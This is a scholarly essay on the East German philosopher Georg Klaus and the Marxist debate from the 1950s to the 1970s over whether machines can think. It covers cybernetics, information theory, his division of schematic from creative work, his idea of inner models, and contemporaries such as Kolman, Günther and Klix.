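# Georg Klaus on whether machines can think

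## Cybernetics and Marxism before 1961

Georg Klaus (1912–1974) was an East German philosopher and logician who did more than anyone else to introduce cybernetics to his country. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies; the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it that name in 1948. It developed alongside the first electronic computers, which soon did mental work that people had always done, such as solving equations and sorting records. In the 1950s, people in both the West and the Soviet bloc debated whether a machine that does such work also thinks. Klaus wrote about this question from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. When he began, defenders of East Germany's official philosophy, dialectical materialism, had only recently dismissed cybernetics as a pseudoscience.

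Klaus came from a poor family in Nuremberg, where his father worked on the railway. He had studied mathematics at Erlangen for three semesters when the Gestapo arrested him in 1933 for his work in the Communist Party. He served a prison sentence, and the Nazis then sent him to Dachau. According to the historian Segal (2001), in *Kybernetik in der DDR*, he kept his mind intact there by playing blindfold chess, and he later became known as a chess master. Franz (2013), in *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«*, the memoir of a former student, dates his release to 1938, while Baker (2011), in *Red Helmsman*, dates it to April 1939. The army called him up in 1942, and he was severely wounded on the eastern front. He took his doctorate at Jena in 1948 under the philosopher Max Bense, and from 1953 he held the chair of logic and theory of knowledge at the Humboldt University in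 East Berlin. He read English and French fluently but knew no Russian.

### Feedback, algorithm, isomorphism

A thermostat shows the basic idea of cybernetics. A thermometer measures the temperature of a room, and a switch turns the heater on when the reading falls below a set value and off when it rises above it. The heater warms the air, which changes the next reading, and that reading determines what the heater does next. Feedback is this return of a system's results to its input, which lets the system correct its behaviour. This loop alone lets a device keep to a goal despite disturbances, which makes its behaviour look purposeful. In 1950 Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth gave an example, quoted by Baker, of a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a driver or mechanical sense organs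 and controls steer the car, implying that it makes none.

An algorithm is a fixed set of rules that solves every problem of a given kind in a finite number of steps. A good example comes from *Co je to kybernetika* (Kolman 1956), a shortened Czech translation of a Moscow lecture by the Soviet mathematician and philosopher Ernst Kolman. He used it to explain how information is measured. A reader looking for one picture in a book of 1,024 pages finds out which half of the book contains it, halves that half, and goes on in the same way. Ten steps are enough, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. The method works for any such book and any picture, and a machine can follow it because it takes no understanding of what the picture shows.

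Two systems are isomorphic if they have the same structure, even if they are made of different materials. More precisely, their elements can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between elements of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. Electric circuits and logic are isomorphic, and Kolman worked through this example. Suppose X is 0 if current passes through a switch and 1 if it does not, and Y describes a second switch in the same way. If the switches are wired in series, current passes only if both let it through, and the value for the pair is X + Y, where 1 + 1 counts as 1. If they are wired in parallel, current passes if either lets it through, and the value is X · Y. If 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false", the series circuit behaves like "and", the parallel circuit like "or", and a switch that opens whenever another closes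 like "not". A suitably wired machine therefore goes through the same pattern of steps as a person working out whether a compound statement is true.

The argument extends easily to thinking machines. Nerve cells also work by all or nothing, since a stimulus either sets off an impulse or does not. If thinking consists in a pattern of such events, and the material doesn't matter, then relays and valves arranged in the same pattern should do what a brain does. Both conditions can be doubted. The brain may do much that can't be described as a pattern of on and off, and having the same structure may not be enough. A map, for example, can share a country's structure without sharing its other properties. Klaus was well prepared for this dispute because his 1948 doctoral thesis dealt with isomorphism in the theory of knowledge, where the concept helps to explain how an idea can correspond to a thing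 made of different material.

### What a Marxist answer had to satisfy

Dialectical materialism holds that matter comes first and that it develops through contradictions into qualitatively new forms. Friedrich Engels set out much of this in unfinished notes that later editors published as *Dialectics of Nature*. He held that motion is the way matter exists, and by motion he meant every kind of change, not only change of place. He distinguished mechanical, chemical, living and social forms of motion, which are levels of material process. Each higher form grows out of the lower ones and still contains them, as a living cell remains a chemical system, but it also has its own laws. Applying this to thought, Engels expected that science would one day trace it to molecular and chemical motions in the brain, but he asked whether that would exhaust what thought is, and clearly believed it would not.

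Lenin added a theory of knowledge in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, written in 1908. He held that things exist independently of anyone's mind, and that sensations and ideas are images of them, which practice shows to be more or less correct. He called this relation reflection. He thought that only organic matter has sensation in the strict sense, but allowed that a similar faculty might lie in the foundations of all matter.

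A Marxist who asked whether machines can think thus had to meet two demands. Thought had to be material, because treating mind or ideas as independent of matter was idealism. It also had to be more than mechanics, because Marxists rejected mechanistic materialism, the view that mind and life are nothing more than the mechanical processes underlying them. These demands are in tension. If the brain is only matter, it is hard to see why other matter, properly arranged, could not think. But if a machine made of valves can think, the difference between a mechanical process and a living, social one begins to look like a difference in how the parts are connected.

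Wiener had made the difficulty sharper. In *Cybernetics* he mocked the older materialists who supposed that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile. He then wrote that "information is information, not matter or energy", and that no materialism could survive without admitting this. Decades later, an East German philosopher told Segal that the sentence had been a thorn in their side. Taken literally, it meant that the world contained something besides matter and energy, which dialectical materialism had no place for.

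### The condemnation of 1952

In May 1950, before anyone in the Soviet press had attacked cybernetics by name, the science editor Boris Agapov wrote an article in the *Literary Gazette* ridiculing the American enthusiasm for computers, as Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) recounts. In April 1952 the same paper printed Mikhail Yaroshevsky's article "Cybernetics – a 'science' of obscurantists". A German translation came out about a month later in the East German magazine *Neue Welt*, and Segal (2009), in *Programmer un pays*, identifies it as the earliest trace of cybernetics in East Germany. In 1953 the Moscow journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) published "Whom does cybernetics serve?", signed "Materialist". The Soviet *Short Philosophical Dictionary* of 1954 called the field a reactionary pseudoscience.

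Some complaints were political, because cybernetics came from the United States and its self-regulating systems seemed to justify the market. Others concerned Ivan Pavlov, whose theory of reflexes was Soviet orthodoxy and had no place for feedback. The philosophical charges closely matched the two demands. Critics called cybernetics idealist because it dealt in equations and treated information as separate from any material. They could cite Lenin, who had complained of physicists for whom matter vanishes and only equations remain. They also suspected it of mechanistic materialism, because Wiener treated living beings and machines alike. The two charges were hard to reconcile, but a defender of cybernetics had to answer both.

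Scholars disagree about how severe the campaign was. Segal found that its leaders came mostly from the humanities, that *Pravda* printed nothing on the subject, and that scientists could keep working on cybernetic problems if they avoided the word "cybernetics". A 1953 Russian translation of papers by Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, omitted the terms "information" and "entropy". Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, goes further and proposes revising the whole story that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics.

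### Kolman's lecture

On 19 November 1954, in the looser climate after Stalin's death, Kolman lectured on "What is cybernetics?" at the Academy of Social Sciences of the party's Central Committee in Moscow. He was an unlikely liberal, since in the early 1940s, as Segal notes, he had sided with Trofim Lysenko, the politically backed agronomist who fought genetics, against the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. *Voprosy filosofii* printed the lecture in 1955, in the same issue as a favourable survey by the scientists Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov, which appeared in Czech as *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956).

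Kolman began by arguing that the capitalist world would hardly pay for institutes, congresses and journals merely to discredit Pavlov. In the English translation that Baker quotes, he wrote that "there are more effective and less expensive ways of carrying on idealist propaganda". He then defined cybernetics, in terms meant to be safe for a materialist, as the study of processes that differ in nature but agree in quantitative form. The theory of oscillations already treated sound, heat, electricity and earthquakes this way, and nobody accused it of reducing one to another. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out much of electrodynamics by comparing the electromagnetic field to an incompressible fluid, while always insisting that electricity is not a fluid.

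This let Kolman accept an analogy between brain and computer while denying that they are the same. He argued that the analogy is sound because nerve tissue and relays both carry electromagnetic processes in a network where each element has only two states. He attributed this likeness to the material unity of the world, citing Lenin's conjecture about a faculty akin to sensation in support. He also turned the charge of idealism back on people who refuse every comparison between organic and inorganic processes, saying that they are often hiding a belief in a special life force.

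Klaus regarded information theory as only a first approximation to human memory. Psychologists had people learn fifty random syllables and counted how many they still knew some days later. Averaged over many people, the results gave a regular curve, which one could also derive from theory, so mathematics could describe some of what happens in remembering. But a machine's store must keep constant properties over time, while a person forms logical connections even between nonsense syllables, and these change the course of forgetting.

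Kolman was less consistent when he discussed a particular machine. An English firm rented schools a metal mouse that ran through a box of 25 cells towards a piece of iron "bacon". On its first run it wandered for 120 seconds; on its second it took the shortest route and needed 15. The firm advertised this as a conditioned reflex. Kolman called it absurd to say that the mouse had formed such a reflex and therefore had a memory, since in his view it had only formed lasting electromagnetic connections. Yet a little later he defended "memory" as the best possible word for a computer's store. He gave no rule for deciding when a mental word applies to a machine literally and when only by analogy, and without one the question of machine thought has no clear answer. He did reject Wiener's claim, made to a French magazine in 1951, that whether a machine thinks is only a matter of definition. Kolman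 considered this pragmatism, the doctrine that the true is whatever is useful.

Kolman turned to mathematics to argue that machines have limits. A computer needs a program, and a good program needs an algorithm for a whole class of problems. Soviet mathematicians, among them Andrei Markov and Pyotr Novikov, had proved that no such algorithm exists for some classes, so one has to attack each case separately. Kolman concluded that no machine could wholly replace the mathematician, but this does not follow. The proofs rule out a single procedure for all the cases, but they do not show that human beings can solve cases that machines cannot, as Alan Turing had already pointed out in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence.

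Kolman still conceded a good deal for a party academy in 1954. He argued that even James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at constant speed, does mental as well as physical work, because without it a person would have to watch the speed and move the valve. He said that technology had until then extended the human hand, and was now beginning to extend the brain and replace some mental functions. He cited Marx as his authority, who had called machines organs of the human brain, created by the human hand. This modest thesis about tools leaves open whether a tool that extends thinking itself thinks.

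### Klaus takes up the subject

The lecture reached East Germany in 1955 as a supplement to the journal *Forum*. Segal credits the initiative to Klaus, although Klaus did not know Russian. By then Klaus had probably known Wiener's work for some years. In an interview in *Rainer Thiel und die Kybernetik* (Thiel 2020), his student Rainer Thiel remembers Klaus holding up *Cybernetics* in front of his class as early as 1951, before the condemnation. Thiel was recalling this almost seventy years later, and he had earlier told Segal only that he guessed Klaus might have obtained the book by 1952. If either date is right, Klaus did not depend on Moscow for his knowledge of cybernetics, though he may well have waited for Moscow before publishing on it.

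Klaus's own first contribution was a 1957 lecture, published that year as the book *Elektronengehirn gegen Menschengehirn?* (Electronic brain against human brain?). In a passage Segal quotes, Heinz Liebscher, another of his doctoral students, described it as an attack on both those who vulgarised cybernetics into mechanistic materialism and those who rejected it in the name of a sham dialectics. In 1958 Klaus wrote an article for *Einheit*, the ruling party's theoretical journal. According to Segal, he spent seven pages on Marx and the Soviet Union before using the word "cybernetics", which he introduced with the question of whether machines can think. An October 1960 article in the party newspaper *Neues Deutschland* presented cybernetics as a confirmation of dialectical materialism and argued that robots cannot think dialectically. Klaus developed his position at length in a book the following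 year.

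## Routine and creative mental work: Klaus's answer of 1961

Klaus gave his fullest early answer in two works of 1961. In the essay *Schematische und schöpferische geistige Arbeit in kybernetischer Sicht* (Schematic and creative mental work from a cybernetic point of view), published in two parts in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie*, he divided mental work into two kinds (Klaus 1961). The other work, his book *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* (Cybernetics from a philosophical point of view), had reached its fourth edition by 1965. Even a critic, Székely, called it the only comprehensive Marxist attempt to address these problems up to then, in *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* (Some philosophical problems of cybernetics, 1963). In April 1961 Klaus also brought together more than thirty scientists to discuss cybernetics, philosophy and society.

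### Schematic and creative work

Schematic mental work, such as adding up a column of figures, follows an algorithm. Creative mental work finds something new without a fixed rule for how to do so. Franz explains that for Klaus the two differ in procedure, because creative thinking works by trial and error instead of following an algorithm.

Franz is summarizing Klaus's work in general here, but the 1961 book already included trial and error. In *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR*, Segal (2021) lists it as one of four methods by which Klaus said cybernetics extends dialectical materialism. The others are the black-box method, which infers how a system works from its inputs and outputs alone; analogy between systems; and the mathematical imitation of dialectical contradictions.

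Klaus described trial and error in more detail in a 1968 book on game theory, in a passage that Franz quotes. He wrote that everything fundamentally new comes about by this method in one way or another. The method does not run in a straight line, and it yields useless, unwanted or unexpected results along with the ones the searcher wants. This makes creativity much less mysterious, since a rat in a maze and a mathematician at a desk both try things and keep what works. But a mathematician doesn't try formulas at random, and trial and error alone doesn't explain why some people's trials are so much better than others'.

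If a task has an algorithm, a machine can in principle do it. Segal's summaries of Klaus's early writings suggest four functions for machines:

- calculating
- holding a process to a set value by feedback
- storing, transmitting and processing information
- working out strategies in a conflict, with the help of game theory

Klaus even thought that game theory made it possible to simulate the class struggle. In his 1958 article for *Einheit*, he had written that the American ENIAC did 250 multiplications a second, the Swedish BESK 3,000 and the Soviet BESM 8,000. He also claimed that there would have been no Sputnik without such machines, and no American atomic bomb without ENIAC. The second claim is wrong for the first bombs, because ENIAC was finished only after Hiroshima.

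Klaus's theory of signs, which he developed in books from 1963 on, helps to explain what such a machine lacks. Following the logician Joseph Bocheński, he distinguished a sign's eidetic sense (its content) from its operative sense (the rules for handling it). A child who multiplies 27 by 34 on paper can rely on the operative sense alone. She has to know when to carry a digit, but she needn't think of 27 of anything. Franz explains that a computer works only with operative signs, so one has to give it instructions and cannot give it a theory. This would limit the machine's understanding however fast it became, but it does not obviously limit its results, because the child still gets the right answer.

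### A chess illustration

Chess, Klaus's own game, shows both kinds of work, although the following example is an illustration and does not come from his writings. Suppose White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. White can win by a fixed rule:

1. Put the rook on a rank (a horizontal row) that cuts the black king off from the white one.
2. Bring the white king up until the two kings face each other with only that rank between them. If the black king attacks the rook, slide the rook to the far end of its rank. If White needs to lose a turn, move the rook one square along the rank.
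3. Give check with the rook along the black king's rank. The black king has to retreat one rank.
4. Repeat until the black king stands on the last rank, where the check is mate.

This takes no judgement, and the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine before the First World War that won this ending.

No comparable rule exists for the middle game. With about 30 legal moves a turn, there are 30² = 900 ways for each side to make one move, 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to make two and 30⁶ = 729 million ways to make three. If BESM had needed only as long to examine a line of play as to do one multiplication, it would have taken under two minutes to look two moves ahead and about 25 hours to look three ahead. A game of forty moves gives 30⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹¹⁸, lines of play. A human player therefore tries out a few promising moves in his head, drops those that fail, and sometimes finds one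 that nobody taught him.

Yet the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because chess is a finite game. Anyone who followed every line to its end, assuming the best replies, would find the best move in any position in a finite number of steps. That procedure is an algorithm by the usual definition, so the middle game does have an algorithm, but not one that anyone can finish in time. If schematic work differs from creative work in having an algorithm that can be finished in time, faster machines and better rules will move the boundary between them.

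### A limit in principle or for the time being

It is harder to establish whether Klaus thought machines could never do creative work. The plainest statement of a permanent limit from these years is the 1960 article in *Neues Deutschland* that denied that robots could think dialectically. But Segal doesn't name the author, so the article is evidence of what the party newspaper would print, not necessarily of what Klaus believed.

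Klaus's commitments suggest that the limit on what machines can do is provisional, partly because machines can work by trial and error. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device of four connected units with swinging magnets. When a disturbance pushed a magnet out of range, its unit switched to another electrical setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and kept switching until the magnets settled. Nobody had specified in advance which settings would work. Segal mentions that Klaus took notes on one of Ashby's books, and that East German writers often used the concept of the homeostat. The homeostat had no ideas, but if creative work is trial and error, the device differs from an inventor in the range of its trials and the quality of its tests, and engineers can improve both.

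The other reason is Klaus's view of dialectics. Thiel (2003), in *Georg Klaus, die Dialektik, die Mathematik und das lösbare Problem disziplinärer Philosophie*, quotes a passage from the 1961 book in which Klaus called the outputs of linear feedback systems mathematical representations of certain types of dialectical contradiction. Klaus added, explicitly as a hypothesis, that all dialectical contradictions can be modelled mathematically.

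A simple heating system shows what he had in mind. Let d be how far a room is from its set temperature, and let the controller at each step apply a correction of k times d. The next deviation is then (1 − k) · d. Starting from 4 degrees:

| Strength of correction, k | Successive deviations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | swings back and forth, then settles |
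| 2 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | swings more and more widely |

The disturbance and the correction oppose each other within one system, and their relation determines what happens to it. In a 1969 dictionary of cybernetics, which Baker quotes second-hand, Klaus described a contradiction as oscillations that grow until they push the system past its limits of stability and destroy its quality. The system in the last row of the table behaves this way.

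If the hypothesis is right, a computer can calculate how any dialectical contradiction will develop, so dialectics as such is not beyond machines. Thinking dialectically might also include noticing the contradiction in the first place, but this is again the difference between schematic and creative work, and it gives no separate reason for a limit. None of the 1961 passages that Segal, Thiel and Székely quote rules out machine creativity forever.

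### Against mechanism and against idealism

Klaus used the same ideas to oppose idealism and to support dialectical materialism. A feedback loop reaches its goal through ordinary causes, whereas idealists had long taken purposeful behaviour as a sign of something immaterial, because a purpose seems to pull events towards a state that does not yet exist. Klaus devoted a 1960 article to this relation between causality and purpose. In the 1961 book, on Segal's summary, he equated feedback with the dialectical relation of cause and effect, and the control loop with dialectical unity. He concluded that Western cyberneticists had been developing dialectical materialism without knowing it. These parallels are suggestive, but likeness between two ideas does not prove that one confirms the other, and an opponent could accept all of control theory and still reject the philosophy.

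Mechanistic materialists treat qualitative differences as only differences of amount, and Marxists who distrusted mathematics suspected it of the same fault. Thiel, in his own wording, attributes to Klaus the reply that mathematics deals with qualities as well as quantities. In the table above, a gradual increase in k takes the system from settling to breaking apart, which is a change of kind. Thiel also recalls a young philosopher who attacked Klaus by arguing that mathematics is really set theory, in which a thing either belongs to a set or does not, and so is the opposite of dialectics. Thiel answered that Klaus had drawn his examples from analysis and algebra, which describe continuous change. That answers the objection about mathematics, but it doesn't show that every qualitative change, including the one from nerve impulses to thought, has a mathematical description.

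### Information as a property of properties

The concept of information forced Klaus to argue on both fronts at once, because Wiener had declared it to be neither matter nor energy. Klaus began from the mathematics. In Claude Shannon's theory a message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a less probable message carries more information. The average over all possible messages is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

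Physicists use the same formula for the entropy of a gas, apart from a constant and the base of the logarithm. This entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements the gas might be in. A message removes this kind of uncertainty, so Klaus called information content "formally a negative entropy" in his 1958 article.

The formula does not define information. According to Segal, Klaus equated information in 1961 with the special relations that unite matter and consciousness. He gave a more exact answer in a philosophical dictionary of 1972, which Baker quotes at length. In it, he agreed with Wiener that information is not a physical object, but denied that this was a reason to add a "third realm of being" beside matter and mind. He wrote that information is neither an object nor a property of an object, but "a property of properties (a second-order predicate)".

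In a traffic light, for example, being red is a property of the lamp. If the light is red half the time and amber an eighth of the time, red carries 1 bit and amber carries 3. These numbers describe the colours as members of a set of possible signals with certain probabilities, not the glass or the current. But the numbers still depend on the colours, and the colours on the lamp, so no third realm is needed.

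In the same entry Klaus maintained that informational processes cannot, even in principle, be reduced to material or energetic ones, and that information is a third essential aspect of matter alongside substance and energy. He could thus argue against idealists that information always needs a material bearer, and against mechanists that physics alone does not fully explain it. The solution is ingenious, but it does not separate people from machines, because the signals in a thermostat are properties of properties in the same sense as those in a brain.

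It also leaves meaning aside, as Shannon had done deliberately. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov told Székely that he kept the word "information" out of his definition of cybernetics because nobody had yet defined the qualitative side of information as precisely as the quantitative. He instead defined the field as the general theory of causal networks, meaning finite systems of nodes in which the states at one moment determine those at the next.

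### Günther's rival reading

Franz ranks Klaus as the second philosopher in Germany, after Gotthard Günther, to take cybernetics as a challenge to philosophy. Günther came to cybernetics from the German idealists Kant, Fichte, Hegel and Schelling, and later worked at the University of Illinois with support from the US Air Force. In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (The consciousness of machines), Günther (1957) argued that a theory of consciousness needs a logic with more than the two values true and false. One of his reasons was that formal logic had to represent the difference between "I" and "you", both of which are subjects.

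In the preface to the enlarged edition of 1963, Klaus took up a point from the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask. A conscious system must be able to process knowledge, but that alone does not make it conscious. Consciousness also depends on how far the system refers back to itself. This criterion is separate from Klaus's division between routine and creative work, since a machine might invent something without being aware of itself, and a self-aware being may do routine sums.

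Günther also rejected the dispute Klaus was engaged in. He wrote in 1963 that, for anyone who understood self-reflecting systems, the choice between idealism and materialism had become meaningless, and so had the question whether man would still be superior to a machine with fully reflexive consciousness. It amused him that Eastern writers, among them Todor Pavlov, passionately insisted that man is superior to the machine in principle, which he said was pure idealism in the old terminology.

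The remark applies to any self-described materialist who reserves thought for human beings no matter what machines become able to do. It would apply to Klaus only if the limit he set on machines were permanent. His account of information also suggests why the old choice between materialism and idealism still matters, since materialists and idealists disagree about whether information could exist without a bearer.

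Klaus and Günther do not seem to have debated this in public. Thiel recalls that Klaus felt a partial kinship with Günther's work but spoke of Günther only in a small circle, which Thiel considered understandable given the suspicion around him. In his 1963 preface, Günther warmly praises dialectical materialism and predicts that the East will reject his picture of it, but he does not mention Klaus.

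### Ley's attack and Klaus's replies

Opposition at home was harsher. The philosopher Hermann Ley, whom Segal describes as an irreconcilable opponent of Klaus, published *Dämon Technik?* (Demon technology?) in 1961. In a passage quoted by Baker, he accused Wiener of making a fetish of information technique and of reducing man to a special modern problem. He thought Wiener had left science for a false utopia. The charge of reduction could also be made against anyone who compared thought with information processing.

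Klaus responded to the critics of cybernetics in "Für und wider die Kybernetik" (For and against cybernetics), published in 1962 in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* alongside two other articles on the subject. In *Cybernetics — Marxism — Jurisprudence*, Csizmas (1971) contrasts Klaus's article with the view of Heinz Barwich, a former director of East Germany's nuclear research institute. Barwich believed that a communist state that adopted cybernetics was making the weapon that would destroy its own ruling class.

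The reply that Baker quotes comes from Klaus's 1964 book *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft*. Klaus granted that capitalism had left its mark on cybernetics and argued that the science could develop fully only under socialism, on a Marxist basis. This was politically shrewd because it turned Ley's complaint into a reason for doing more cybernetics. But it concerns where the science came from and whom it serves, and does not address whether describing a person as an information-processing system leaves out something essential. The distinction between schematic and creative work is a better answer to that question, provided creative work is more than trial and error.

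Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a younger scholar, wrote a review of the 1961 book accusing Georg Klaus of introducing cybernetics dogmatically, but the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* did not print it. Segal attributes such omissions to Klaus's standing as a survivor of Dachau and a two-time winner of the National Prize.

### Székely, Kalmár and the limits of imitation

Székely's complaint was more technical. On page 27 of the 1961 book, Klaus defined cybernetics as the science of the connection of possible dynamic self-regulating systems with their subsystems. Székely objected that "connection" is far too general. For example, a heart is connected to the body it belongs to by adding to its weight, but cybernetics doesn't study that connection. Klaus could have answered that he meant the connections by which a system regulates itself, but the definition doesn't contain that restriction, so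 Székely was right about the wording.

He preferred a definition that the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár had proposed at a 1959 conference in Leipzig. Kalmár defined cybernetics as the study of the general laws by which material systems are organised and process information, especially for control, so far as these laws hold independently of any particular form of motion. Székely added that these general laws always work through the laws of the particular system. A thermostat and a warm-blooded animal both regulate temperature by feedback, but the thermostat uses a switch, while the animal uses blood vessels and sweat. The same theory can therefore describe both without reducing the animal to a thermostat.

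The second part of Kalmár's definition bears directly on thinking machines. Cybernetics, he said, also examines how far lower forms of motion can imitate higher ones in given, delimited functions, and tries to determine the limits of such imitation. On this definition, the limits have to be researched for each function, whereas *Neues Deutschland* had settled them in advance. Anyone who asks whether machines can think also has to specify the function. Torres Quevedo's machine, for example, completely imitated a chess player in winning with a rook, but did not imitate one at all in choosing to play chess.

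## Machines with an inner model: Klaus from 1964 to 1973

Kalmár wanted researchers to examine the limits of imitation function by function. In his later books, Klaus took up the ability to try out an action mentally before taking it, which is much closer to thinking than winning at chess with a rook is. A chess player uses this ability when he works out where a move leads before touching a piece. Klaus explained it by an inner model of the surroundings, and he did not limit it to people.

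Klaus took the idea of an inner model from the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch. Steinbuch had worked on the *Lernmatrix* (learning matrix), an electrical circuit that imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex, as Aumann (2007) describes in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*. A reflex only connects a signal with a response, so a dog that salivates at a bell isn't comparing alternatives. In Steinbuch's definition of "model structure", which Franz quotes from a 1971 edition, the system does compare them. Before acting, it tests on an internal model how the outside world would probably react to various measures, then carries out only the one that brings the desired reaction. It learns by improving the model based on its successes and failures.

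Klaus built this into a general theory. According to Franz's summary, the inner model is the part of a system that stores and processes data. It must behave like the original in the respects that matter and allow conclusions about the original that nobody put into it. In *Spieltheorie in philosophischer Sicht* (Game theory from a philosophical point of view, 1968), Klaus called building such a model the highest form of a system's dealings with its environment. He ascribed inner models to organisms in general and also considered "thinking machines" that have them. Franz believes the idea would have let Klaus give up Lenin's notion of mental images altogether, though Klaus left this open.

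### Two grades of automaton

Klaus distinguished two grades of automaton with an inner model. In the lower grade, the designer supplies the model and it never changes. Such systems process information only according to that model, and so "correspond, so to speak, to apriorism in the theory of knowledge", the doctrine that some knowledge precedes all experience and shapes what we can learn from it. In the higher grade, success and failure change the model. Franz paraphrases Klaus as saying that one can experiment on the model only when it can change in this way. Franz takes the quotation from the 1973 edition of *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft*. Klaus first published the book in 1964 but thoroughly revised it in the early 1970s, so the passage is firm evidence only of his views in his last years.

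The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas brought out in 1883, shows the difference, although the following example is an illustration and not Klaus's own. Three discs of different sizes lie on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring them to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With S, M and L for the small, middle and large discs, the best solution is:

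| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S, M, L | | |
| 1. S to C | M, L | | S |
| 2. M to B | L | M | S |
| 3. S to B | L | S, M | |
| 4. L to C | | S, M | L |
| 5. S to A | S | M | L |
| 6. M to C | S | | M, L |
| 7. S to C | | | S, M, L |

No solution is shorter. The large disc can reach C only when both smaller discs are on B, and getting them there takes three moves. The large disc then needs one move, and bringing the other two on top of it takes three more.

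A machine of the lower grade gets the complete rules from its designer. Three discs on three pegs can form 3³ = 27 positions. The machine works out on its model every position one move from the start, then every new one two moves away, and so on. Seven rounds yield 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4 and 8 new positions, which with the start make 27, and the wanted position turns up in the seventh. The machine then traces the path back and moves the real discs without a mistake, because it has made all its mistakes on the model. But if somebody blocks the way from A to C, the model will still show the first move as possible, and the machine will keep trying it.

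A machine of the higher grade can start with a worse model and improve it. Suppose its model lacks the rule about size. It then predicts a solution in five moves: small disc to B, middle disc on top, large disc to C, middle disc to C, small disc to C. The second move fails, so the machine records that the middle disc cannot go on the small one and plans again. Only three pairings break the rule (middle on small, large on small, and large on middle), so after at most three failures the machine always solves the puzzle from the starting position in seven moves.

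In one sense the first machine already experimented on its model, since it tried out moves there. Klaus presumably meant that the second machine can also try out changes to the model itself. But the designer has still decided that the model consists of discs, pegs and forbidden pairings, and this machine could not learn from its failures any concept that its model has no place for. Franz's paraphrase is consistent with this limit, because it describes experience as modifying what the designer put in, not replacing it.

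### Students against a computer

In 1968 the psychologist Friedhart Klix had students at the Humboldt University compete with a computer at the same puzzle, a contest Liggieri describes in *Mit Computern spielen*. The winner was whoever reached the goal fastest in the fewest moves. The computer was a ZRA 1 from Carl Zeiss Jena, the first that East German industry manufactured. Klix wanted to understand how people solve problems, and a program that used human strategies would help to explain this if it behaved like a human player. Klix knew Klaus's ideas at first hand. Thiel (2001), in *Die Pattern der Dialektik als gemeinsamer Gegenstand von Philosophie, Mathematik und Kybernetik*, lists him among those who heard Klaus speak at the April 1961 meeting on cybernetics.

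He gave the program three strategies. The first was trial and error, which scored a move as good if it visibly brought the discs closer to the goal. The second imitated the human dislike of disorder. Klix scored every arrangement of the discs for order, rating compact piles of three or four high and arrangements that used all three pegs low, and the computer preferred the highest score. The third was planning ahead, which can look a few steps ahead at every possible move or further ahead at only the most promising ones.

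The three-disc solution shows why the first two strategies are not enough. Move 3 takes the small disc off the goal peg, so a program that counted discs on C would score it as a mistake. After moves 2 and 5 the discs lie on three different pegs, which is the least orderly arrangement. No solution can avoid this, because the middle disc can leave the large one only when the small one is elsewhere, and it then has to go to the remaining peg. A program therefore has to look far enough ahead to accept a position that seems worse.

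The students and the computer learned differently. At first the students preferred moves that led far away from the starting position, and got stuck after at most seven moves. They then began to think backwards from the goal. This gave them intermediate goals, such as first getting every disc except the two largest onto C, and greatly reduced their disorderly searching. Klix conjectured that emotion and the motivation to find a solution played a part. Liggieri reports no scores, so it is unclear whether the students or the computer did better.

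The result matters for Klaus's two grades because the students, who knew the rules from the beginning, changed how they used their model of the puzzle without improving the model itself. Steinbuch's definition of learning does not mention this kind of change. A machine could also work backwards, since every move in this puzzle is reversible and the search could start from the goal. But the program could not recognise that its method had failed and choose another. Klix concluded that he would have to build in a process of independent relearning so that the machine could become innovative. He thus treated closing this gap as a task for the programmer, although in 1978 he also wrote that human intelligence has some qualities found nowhere else.

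### Playing with signs

Klaus's theory of signs distinguishes people from machines in a different way. In his view, computers work only with operative signs, which direct operations, and not with eidetic signs, which carry content. In the 1968 book he found both kinds in Hermann Hesse's novel *The Glass Bead Game*, whose players combine ideas from all the arts and sciences. He wrote that the player first assigns signs with content to objects and their relations, then works only with the signs' operative sense. Franz adds that Klaus was convinced that people think more productively when they replace thoughts with material symbols in this way.

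A passage from his *Spezielle Erkenntnistheorie* (Special theory of knowledge, 1965) gives the reason. People can develop the full possibilities of a system of symbols only if they stop requiring every symbol to depict something real. In doing so, they build up reserves of symbol systems, some of which may later turn out to describe reality. For example, Bernhard Riemann worked out a geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Albert Einstein used it sixty years later in his theory of gravitation.

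If detachment from content is an advantage, a machine that has only operative signs is well suited to this kind of work. *Kybernetik und Erkenntnistheorie* (Cybernetics and the theory of knowledge), which Klaus published in 1966 and Franz quotes from a 1969 edition, looked forward to machines that could "play" with material symbols at a speed and on a scale that people could never match, because their nerve impulses are slow. The quotation marks around "play" suggest that Klaus did not want to credit the machine with everything that a human player does.

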